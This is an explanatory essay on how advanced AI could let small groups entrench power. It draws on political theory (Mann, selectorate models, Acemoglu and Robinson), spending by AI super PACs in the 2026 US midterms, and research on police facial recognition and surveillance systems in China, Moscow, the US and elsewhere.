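# Advanced AI and the concentration of power: how entrenched groups keep control, and when removing them turns violent

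## What holds power in place, and what advanced AI changes

Political power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when other people resist. Rulers and heads of companies have it only because large numbers of people do what they ask. Soldiers obey orders, officials carry out decisions, workers produce goods and citizens pay taxes. When enough of these people stop cooperating, the ruler risks losing power. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of the work for which rulers have needed people. Some researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should direct and control AI, therefore worry about entrenched groups, meaning people or organisations that hold power and can resist losing it. Advanced AI might make such groups much harder to remove.

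### Four sources of power

In 1986 the sociologist Michael Mann proposed that power in any society comes from ideological, economic, military and political organisations. Domhoff summarises the scheme in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power belongs to organisations concerned with meaning, norms and ritual, and the Catholic Church is the main historical example. Economic power comes from control over how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the state's regulation of a territory, including making rules and settling disputes. A creed or a fortune gives little power without an organisation behind it. Mann chose these four because they have proved the most useful ways of organising people, not because people desire them most.

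Each kind of power can be used to gain the others. Money buys political influence, a religious movement can raise an army, and an army can take over a state. None of the four is the basis of the others, although one or two usually dominate at a given time.

Mann separates military power from state power. Most theorists treat armed force as part of state power, and Schroeder calls the separation contentious in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on Mann. Mann had historical grounds for it. Most states in history have not controlled all the armed forces on their territory, and even an army that officially answers to the government remains a distinct body, which is why generals can overthrow politicians. A ruler who legally commands the army therefore cannot be sure that it will obey.

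Mann's history also includes a military invention that changed who depended on whom. Medieval lords dominated the peasantry with their own armed horsemen and had little need for a state. Then, in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315, spear-armed infantry in close formation defeated mounted nobles. The nobility had to turn to the state for standing armies of foot soldiers, and heavy guns that could destroy castles also made nobles more dependent on the state. According to Domhoff, only states with large armies survived from then on, and only states that kept the loyalty of lords and merchants could pay for them. Rulers came to need the support of more people, and the worry about AI is that it could let them rely on fewer.

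Another of Mann's distinctions helps explain why. Despotic power is power over society, which lets a ruler act without asking anyone. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions there. Feudal states had little of either, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both. On Schroeder's reading, present-day democracies have little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. They acquired the latter through close ties to the groups they governed, and those ties gave the groups influence over the state. A government that could run schools, tax offices and police forces with machines might have infrastructural power without having to give anyone that influence.

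### Why a small ruling coalition is cheap

The ruling coalition is the set of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, and its size varies widely. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) calls it the "winning coalition" and distinguishes it from the "selectorate", the larger pool of people who have some chance of joining it. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Saddam's position depended on the Republican Guard and a clan of close kinsmen. Bill Clinton's coalition in 1992 was about 43 percent of American voters, or perhaps only the share he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent.

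*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a small example of how the size of a leader's coalition affects which spending its members prefer. A leader has $1,000 to spend on either a public good, such as clean courts or safe roads, or private favours for the coalition. The public good brings a benefit worth $20 to every person in the country. If the coalition has 10 members, they will prefer favours, because each can receive $100. If it has 100 members, they will prefer the public good, because each can receive only $10 in favours. The two options are worth the same to members of a coalition of 50. Matching the $20 benefit with favours costs the leader $200 with 10 supporters, leaving $800 to keep or to spend on holding off rivals. With 100 supporters it would cost $2,000, more than the leader has.

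Small coalitions also tend to be loyal, at least where the selectorate is large. A supporter who helps a challenger take power cannot be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition. In the model, the chance of a place is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 10, the chance is one in two if the selectorate is 20, which may make defecting worth the risk, but only one in a thousand if the selectorate is 10,000. In the Soviet Union, nearly any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could always replace a disloyal official. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a leader who cares only about staying in office would choose a tiny coalition inside a huge selectorate, which in practice means rigged elections in which everyone may vote.

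Scholars dispute how well the theory fits the data. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, re-estimated the main statistical results with a corrected method and found that the most important ones did not hold, because coalition size had been serving as a proxy for democracy. The scholars who developed the theory conceded the flaw in the method but maintained that coalition size does predict how much a government spends on public goods. Other scholars think that who is in the coalition matters more than how many. These disputes don't affect the theory's arithmetic, which assumes only that a leader has limited money and that supporters can leave. But they are a reason for caution in predicting how a particular government will behave from the size of its coalition alone.

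Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always needed the support of military commanders, intelligence services and senior officials, and that chief executives similarly depend on boards and senior managers. Loyal AI systems could do much of what these people do. In the selectorate model, the size of the coalition is a fixed feature of the political system, but AI might let a ruler shrink it. A ruler who needed only three supporters could match the public good in the example for $60. Stead and Hobbs call a wider version of this change "human redundancy", in which the public loses the leverage it had through its labour, spending and military service.

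### Leaders, regimes and coups

Removing a ruler does not always remove the regime, which is the set of formal and informal rules that decide which group provides the leaders and who can constrain them. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses this definition and catalogues 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. When assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the regime, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime survived. When mass protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, the monarchy fell too, and clerics built a new autocracy on different rules. In Tunisia in 2011, the dictator Zine Ben Ali fled, and military and civilian elites who had supported him cooperated to move the country towards democracy.

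The Egyptian outcome is the most common. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one leadership change in four therefore led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues also calculate that counting every fallen leader as a fallen regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent.

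Venezuela is a recent example. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over. Reuters' *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela* (2026) described her as part of the small group that had run the country all along. Experts cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* thought the prospects for regime change were bleak. Six months later Rodríguez was still acting president, but her 180-day mandate was about to run out. According to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026), it was unclear what would come next.

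A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from inside the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a widely used list of coups, count only attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet, but Frondizi stayed in office, so the episode is not on the list. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a rule Powell and Thyne still apply in their updates for 2026. The active force can be as small as the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A group that small wins because the rest of the army does not intervene, whether from confusion, inertia or fear of bloodshed.

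An uprising starts outside the state, with crowds, strikers or rebels. But it may succeed through defection inside the state, when soldiers, police or officials refuse orders or change sides.

Democracies can also erode gradually, as an elected government weakens the courts, the press and the electoral process, often by legal means. If a president does this until voters can no longer remove him, it does not count as a coup in Powell and Thyne's list, because nobody has unseated the executive. Some scholars call it a self-coup, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis from a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems, describes the line between such a takeover and backsliding as "blurry and political". It also notes that full slides into dictatorship have been rare and that mature democracies have had almost no coups, but those records come from a world in which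 a takeover needed a lot of human help.

### What counts as extreme concentration

Power is already unequal. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men together own around $1 trillion. Yet more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has sales equal to only about 0.6 percent of world output. "Extreme" concentration of power means something well beyond this.

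80,000 Hours sets the threshold at a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power (Mann's four sources). That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The arrangement must become so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

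A group that controlled every important decision in the world for five years and then lost control would meet the 80,000 Hours definition during those years, but it would fail Stead and Hobbs's test of entrenchment. If a dictator used AI to become unremovable in a country of fifty million people, 80,000 Hours would count this as at most a step towards meeting its definition, since no single government today makes all the important decisions. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, the answer depends on whether "a majority of people" means most of that country or most of humanity. They write elsewhere of global disempowerment, which suggests they mean most of humanity.

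Neither definition specifies how small the group must be. An "actor" can be one person, a company, or a whole government with thousands of officials who quarrel among themselves. Coalition theory suggests counting only the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power, which is a better test than a headcount. Permanence is even harder to judge, because nobody can observe in advance that an arrangement will never end. 80,000 Hours leaves permanence out of its definition and argues for it separately, on the grounds that a government run by AI systems might keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. An arrangement of power that has become practically impossible to reverse is usually called lock-in. For most purposes, it is enough to use what the two definitions share: a very small group makes the decisions that matter, and nobody else can effectively check or remove it.

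Concentration of power overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone having set out to take it. But in the gradual case, AI systems might end up with the power instead of any human group.

### AI at the end of 2026, and who controls it

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents that pursue a goal through many steps, using software, with little supervision. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. Anyone can download the best Chinese models,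 which are some months behind. Control of hardware is more concentrated than control of software. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

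These figures show who could concentrate power, not that anyone will. 80,000 Hours itself lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may be too weak for any developer to pull far ahead. People who are powerful today, including voters and the press in democracies, have strong reasons to resist a newcomer if they can see what is happening. A would-be autocrat who doubts that an AI system will stay obedient may not dare to rely on it. Rapid change weakens these defences, because institutions that could adapt over thirty years may not be able to do so in three.

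Much therefore depends on whether AI will make rulers harder to remove, or whether they will still need people who can refuse to cooperate. If it does make them harder to remove, the history of removal matters more, because a public that expects to lose its leverage might want to act while it still has some. Has removing entrenched groups usually involved bloodshed, and what was different where it did not? Does faster change in politics or in AI make violence more likely?

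## Why people in power block some changes and welcome others

In the first half of the nineteenth century, the governments of Russia and Austria held back railways and factories, even though rulers who live off taxes have reason to want their country to grow richer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, attribute this to a political replacement effect: rulers block a useful innovation because it would make them easier to replace. "Innovation" here includes new courts, secure property rights and any reform that encourages investment.

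Acemoglu and Robinson think the main obstacle to new technology is powerful groups' fear of losing political power, rather than businesses' and landowners' fear of losing income, as an older explanation holds. A group that will still control the state after the change can tax the new industry to make up for its losses. Britain's landed aristocracy kept its political power and went along with industrialisation, even though it lowered the value of land. A group that expects to lose control of the state cannot rely on taxes, and if others promised to compensate it, it could not make them keep the promise once it was out of power.

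### The ruler's calculation

An innovation can weaken a ruler in several ways. It may enrich merchants or manufacturers, who then use the money to compete for power. It can also make revolts harder to predict. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and knows that only four of his ten provinces are restless, so he can station 250 in each. If new industry moves people and wealth around so much that he no longer knows where a revolt might start, he has to spread the soldiers over all ten provinces, with 100 in each. Finally, a ruler who has held power for a long time presumably has skills and connections that suit present conditions, and they may be worth little if conditions change.

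Acemoglu and Robinson's model represents all this as the loss citizens would bear if they replaced the ruler. The ruler first decides whether to allow the innovation. Chance then determines the size of that loss, and the citizens decide whether to replace him. A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on. His successor always allows the innovation because he has just taken power and gains from the extra output.

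Suppose a country produces 100 a year and could produce 110 with the innovation. If the ruler allows it, the disruption leaves him vulnerable to removal. The cost of replacing him could be anything from −30 to 70, with every value equally likely. (A negative cost means the ruler is so incompetent that the country gains by replacing him.) The citizens already have the innovation, so they remove him only if the cost is below zero, which gives him a 70 percent chance of staying.

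If a ruler blocks an innovation worth 10 to citizens, his position stays as strong as before, and the cost of removing him is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A successor would adopt the innovation, so the citizens remove the ruler if the cost is below 10. He therefore has a 90 percent chance of staying in power.

The ruler's tax income is a fixed share of output, so he can compare his options by multiplying output by his chance of staying in power to tax it. Allowing the innovation gives 0.7 × 110 = 77, and blocking it gives 0.9 × 100 = 90. He therefore blocks it, and the country loses out on a 10 percent rise in output, even though the innovation would have cost nothing to introduce.

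In general, the ruler allows the innovation if

α × (½ + µ) ≥ ½ + γµ − (α − 1).

Here α is output after the innovation divided by output before it (1.1 in the example). The incumbent's advantage, µ, is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has allowed the change, as a fraction of output (0.2). The last term, γ, is how many times larger that advantage is if he keeps things as they are (2.5). The expressions ½ + µ and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) are his chances of staying in power, so neither can go below 0 or above 1. Changing only µ produces three different rulers:

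| Ruler's position | Chance of staying if he allows it | Chance of staying if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition (µ = 0) | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 | Allows |
| Some advantage, but under threat (µ = 0.2) | 70% | 90% | 77 | 90 | Blocks |
| Fully secure (µ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 | Allows |

The paper's main result is that rulers block change when they have something to protect and a real chance of losing it. With these numbers, those are the rulers with µ between about 0.11 and 0.41. A ruler with no advantage over his rivals has to deliver growth, because citizens will probably remove him if he doesn't. A fully secure ruler can allow change and tax the proceeds.

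Rulers also find small improvements easier to refuse than large ones. The threatened ruler in the middle row would accept an innovation that raised output by 18 percent, partly because there would be more to tax and partly because citizens would be angrier at going without it.

Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers are more likely to block change when office brings them large incomes that don't depend on the new technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. By the same logic, a ruler who expects prison or death after losing office has more to lose. They also argue that an educated workforce makes blocking less attractive because it raises the gains from industry, and that a dangerous neighbour does too because a country that falls behind in technology is easier to invade.

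### Railways and revolution

When officials brought the Austrian emperor Francis I a plan for a steam railway, he refused "lest revolution might come into the country". According to historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson, his government feared that factory workers would spread revolutionary ideas, and it tried to keep people on the land. Construction of the first line began only after Francis died in 1835, and vigorous support for industry came only after the revolution of 1848.

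Under Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, officials worried that industry would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would let them move about. Russia had 653 miles of railway in 1855, against 8,054 in England and 17,398 in the United States, according to a Russian-language book published by Mann, Ivanov and Ferber. Defeat in the Crimean War changed the policy. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways, freed the serfs and brought in a Western legal system. Industry grew quickly, and so did the urban unrest that officials had feared, which culminated in the revolution of 1905.

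The paper's examples of secure elites are the landowners of Britain and Germany. The House of Lords protected British landowners, who gave up power in stages over about a century. Many of them also had money in trade. Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, opposed industry in the east of the country until the mid-1800s. They stopped resisting after they allied with industrialists and won a political settlement that let them block laws they disliked. Industrial output per head grew much more in Germany than in Austria-Hungary or Russia, according to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce. On a scale where Britain's output per head in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32, and Russia from 6 to 20.

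The cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Acemoglu and Robinson judge how secure each elite was from the same history they want to explain, and they call their readings speculative. The model can also explain Russia's change of course in more than one way, since defeat revealed a foreign threat and probably also weakened the tsar at home.

Historians also disagree about what the tsars wanted. Haywood (2025), in *Russia Enters the Railway Age*, a blogger's review of a history of the subject, says Nicholas wanted a rail network across the whole empire to make Russia "richer and stronger". Pieczewski, by contrast, describes a tsarist policy of keeping a "railway desert", with measurable losses in the Polish lands under Russian rule. Profit also played a part. Nefedov (2022), in *Economic Policy and Railway Construction under Alexander II (1855–1865)*, says Russian landowners wanted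 lines from the interior to the seaports so that they could export grain. Arslanov (2016), in a critique of Acemoglu and Robinson's broader work on institutions and growth, finds a systematic bias in how they interpret historical cases.

The direct evidence of motive is stronger than the comparison between countries. Francis gave a political reason for refusing the railway, which establishes that the replacement effect happens. It is much less certain how much of Europe's uneven growth the effect explains.

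### Which kind of innovation AI is

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an innovation either weakens the ruler or leaves his position unchanged. But an AI system that finds dissidents or replaces unreliable officials strengthens whoever controls it, so a ruler would want it even if it made the country no richer. Chinese local governments that bought facial recognition after unrest did so at least partly to increase their control.

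Such tools might also change how a ruler treats other innovations. Suppose AI surveillance raised the threatened ruler's advantage from 0.2 to 0.5. He would move from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, and could safely allow the innovation he had been blocking. Rulers like Francis protected their power by keeping their countries backward, and in Russia that backwardness eventually contributed to a lost war. If AI let rulers have both growth and security, repression would lose one of its main drawbacks for them.

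But AI can also create rivals. The tsar's officials feared crowds of workers, but AI companies produce a great deal with few employees, so a government may have more to fear from their owners than from their workers. Models that anyone can download also make opposition groups more capable. A ruler in the middle of the table has reason to restrict uses of AI that strengthen rivals, and he can still adopt the ones that help him.

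Japan's rulers had almost closed the country to foreign trade until an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853 and convinced them that they had to catch up. They industrialised fast, but they entrusted much of the new industry to the zaibatsu, a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. They also stripped the great lords of power and adopted a constitution that reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as a way to industrialise with the least risk of losing power. A government today could do the same with AI by licensing a few friendly companies and denying advanced chips to everyone else. AI would be easier to control this way than railways were, because a handful of companies already control most of the hardware.

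Few governments are likely to refuse AI altogether, because the possible gains are large and a state that abstained would risk falling behind its rivals. In the model, both are reasons to allow change. Governments can still choose who may use AI and for what.

### Why small groups win arguments about rules

In a democracy no single ruler decides whether to block a change, so people who would lose from it have to persuade legislators to stop it. The economist Mancur Olson explains in *collective action* (2008) why small groups are better at this than large ones. A law that favours an industry benefits every company in it, including those that did nothing to bring it about, so each company is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying.

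Suppose a law would bring its beneficiaries $100 million in total, and a campaign for it costs $1 million. If the beneficiaries are ten identical companies, each would gain $10 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still be $9 million ahead. If they are a million consumers, each would gain $100. No consumer would spend $1 million to get that, and a $20 contribution would make no noticeable difference to the outcome. Olson points out that no major country has an organisation that most of its consumers belong to, and that the unemployed are not organised anywhere.

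Large groups can get round the problem with selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations take their dues out of the rebates that members receive from associated cooperatives and insurers. But established groups have better access to these incentives than people at the bottom. Doctors and lawyers usually organise before unions appear, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson concludes that collective action tends to favour the establishment.

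Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, objects that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical studies often find them more active. Both claims can be true, since a large group needs only a few committed members to get started. Elections also give large groups an easy way to act, since voting takes about an hour, while a national advertising campaign costs millions.

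### What AI companies spent on American elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested both claims. AI money reached them mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total excludes races for state office, where both sides of the regulation debate were also spending money, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

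Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its supporters argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American developers. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described a further aim of punishing lawmakers who push state rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave the same amount. These four people, who supplied $75 million in total, are a clear example of Olson's small group.

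The industry was divided, however. A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards with significant backing from Anthropic, which supports regulation, arguing that advanced models carry serious risks. Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself.

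An AI company can also benefit from the rules it supports, whether they are light or strict. Light rules save developers money, while strict rules may hurt small competitors more than a leading developer that can afford to comply.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running in a Democratic primary for Congress. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Sledge calculates from federal filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. In Stan's slightly higher count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also advocated regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

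After that, the networks moved their money away from close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum in such a race was the $4.8 million that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress.

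Voters may oppose a new technology if they expect to bear its costs while others take the gains. A politician facing strong competition may then block it to stay in office. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts the opposite, because in the model an innovation raises everyone's income and citizens always welcome it.

Super PACs can report high win rates because they spread money over races that their candidates were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled its strategy. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Spending on safe candidates buys goodwill, but much of the network's influence came from lawmakers' fear of what it could do to them. White thinks the losses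 have weakened that fear considerably.

The spending also caused trouble inside the companies. OpenAI employees criticised Brockman's donation as the leadership's attempt to block regulation, and a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Brockman had described the gift as personal. In June 2026 he told staff that the super PAC he had funded had become a distraction and he had no plans to give more, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had declared that no outside political group spoke for it. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

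Election results don't fully measure influence over legislation, because a legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores may decide not to propose a bill. The RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, has survived so far. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

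## How governments use AI to watch, predict and steer dissent

In the 2010s, Chinese police forces and other security agencies signed tens of thousands of contracts with makers of facial-recognition systems. These contracts are some of the best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control, because researchers can match them with records of protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches the two to test whether unrest leads local governments to buy the technology, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. It also examines how winning police contracts affects the companies.

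### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The records of unrest come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To find the purchases, Beraja and colleagues searched almost three million government contracts for deals with any of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Security agencies had signed 28,023 of these deals. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

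Restless cities may differ from quiet ones in wealth, size and much else, so a direct comparison could mislead. The researchers instead followed each prefecture (usually a city and the country around it) over time, using this equation:

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes anything about a place that stays constant. The quarter effect removes anything that happens across the whole country at once, such as a national policing campaign. The controls account for the local economy, population and government revenue. β then measures how much more AI the police buy after a place has more unrest than usual.

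Beraja and colleagues estimate β at about 0.20, with unrest and AI purchases both measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a figure typically varies. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, was followed by a rise in AI purchases of 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and peaked one quarter after it, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

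Something else could still cause both the unrest and the police purchases, such as a factory closure that angers workers and makes officials nervous. To deal with this, the researchers used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that affects unrest but should not affect police purchases in any other way. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measurements, the combinations that best predicted unrest. One of the strongest predictors was thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers then looked only at how police responded to the unrest predicted by the weather combinations.

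With this method, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and across 100 splits the median estimate was 0.24. The higher figures may therefore be partly due to chance, though the conclusion that unrest leads to purchases does not depend on them.

Measuring whether the technology works is harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it may have more unrest than others even if the AI reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by comparing how much unrest rose in prefectures with different amounts of police AI when conditions favoured protest. In prefectures with an average amount, a one standard deviation rise in favourable conditions increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In those with one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. A similar rise in the combined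 stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect from 0.91 to 0.34, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

AI contracts signed by public bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks had no significant effect either. This makes it less likely that the explanation is just that well-run cities have both newer technology and calmer residents. Still, the estimate for police AI on its own is imprecise. In its simplest form, it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, but it meets it once the researchers account for population.

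A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. On a small scale, these governments needed fewer people to keep control.

The contracts helped the companies too. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years these firms had produced about ten extra software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became more likely to export, and the researchers found no sign that their competitors suffered. A police contract brings money and access to government data, which a firm can use to improve its other products. Fear of unrest helped to pay for a new industry in China, whereas Francis I of Austria kept out railways because he feared revolution.

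Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI. They infer the political motive for a contract from its timing. Because they studied only facial recognition, they can't tell whether the boom drew talent away from other kinds of AI. Places with more police AI may also have had stricter censorship, which would make unrest seem to fall. This is probably not the explanation, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are for censors.

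The China Dissent Monitor, a project that tracks protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent in China even as surveillance has deepened, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the results in *AI-tocracy*, since dissent might have risen faster without the technology. But in those results the technology removes only a quarter of the effect of conditions that favour protest, which is far from total control.

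### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Governments of every kind use this technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries. It follows each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present state, to look for features that make authoritarian practices easier. It draws on audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, journalism and reports by human rights groups.

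| System | Where | What it does | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car licence plates in over 6,000 cities | Police often log vague reasons for their searches, so audits achieve little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Let 13 police forces look for suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, and guidance is a patchwork |
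| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city scrapped it |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended people to the Israeli army as targets | It had a 10 percent error rate, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines medical, phone, location and other data on Uyghurs | Simple rules determine whom the police detain |
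| Sfera | Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay with their faces | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests |

Sania and colleagues found no clear link between the harmful features and the type of government, though they had expected one. Linked databases, gaps in the law and officials who skipped their checks appeared in both democracies and autocracies. Central control made abuse easier in Moscow and Xinjiang, while the problem in the United States was a lack of central control. Flock Safety's customers include businesses and residents' associations, and federal agencies have used informal sharing arrangements to get around state laws.

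The comparison doesn't establish that democracies use AI as harshly as autocracies do. Sania and colleagues looked for dangerous features and left the features that restrain abuse for later work. Six well-documented cases also can't show how common such abuse is. One difference in the table is suggestive, though. Of the six governments, only Amsterdam is known to have formally dismantled its system, which it did after testing it for bias and publishing the results. By contrast, Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services.

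Russians have had little success in challenging government surveillance systems. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had held a one-man demonstration. He won his case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026).

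Governments can also buy much of this technology ready-made. China built its surveillance state over decades, on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police. Carrozza and colleagues think the greater danger now lies in countries that never had such a network. Myanmar's military rulers could clearly use Chinese systems, and the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are interested too. A facial-recognition network is hard to remove once officials have linked it to a national identity database, even under a new government.

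### The calibration dilemma

In Moscow, many people who had joined earlier protests told reporters that police arrested them shortly before big public holidays. In these cases the police already knew whom they were looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding known people, but they doubt that it can pick out future opponents from millions of citizens who have done nothing yet.

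Any system of this kind gives each person a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to act on. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. A loose threshold might catch 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else. A strict one might catch 60 percent of the organisers and wrongly flag 0.01 percent of everyone else.

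| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers caught | 990 | 600 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 400 |
| Innocent people flagged | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total flagged | about 101,000 | about 1,600 |
| Organisers as a share of those flagged | 1% | 38% |

A system that is right 99 percent of the time therefore produces a list on which 99 names out of 100 are wrong. This happens because other people outnumber organisers by 9,999 to one, so even a small error rate among them swamps the correct results. In general, the share of flagged people who are organisers is

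(p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of organisers in the population (0.0001 here), c is the proportion of organisers the system catches, and f is the proportion of other people it wrongly flags.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between these two kinds of error the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the police act on the long list, they waste time and anger tens of thousands of people, who learn that obedience does not protect them. If they use the short list, 400 organisers remain free and the government may feel safer than it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the long list and the short one, tightening control when nervous and loosening it after a backlash.

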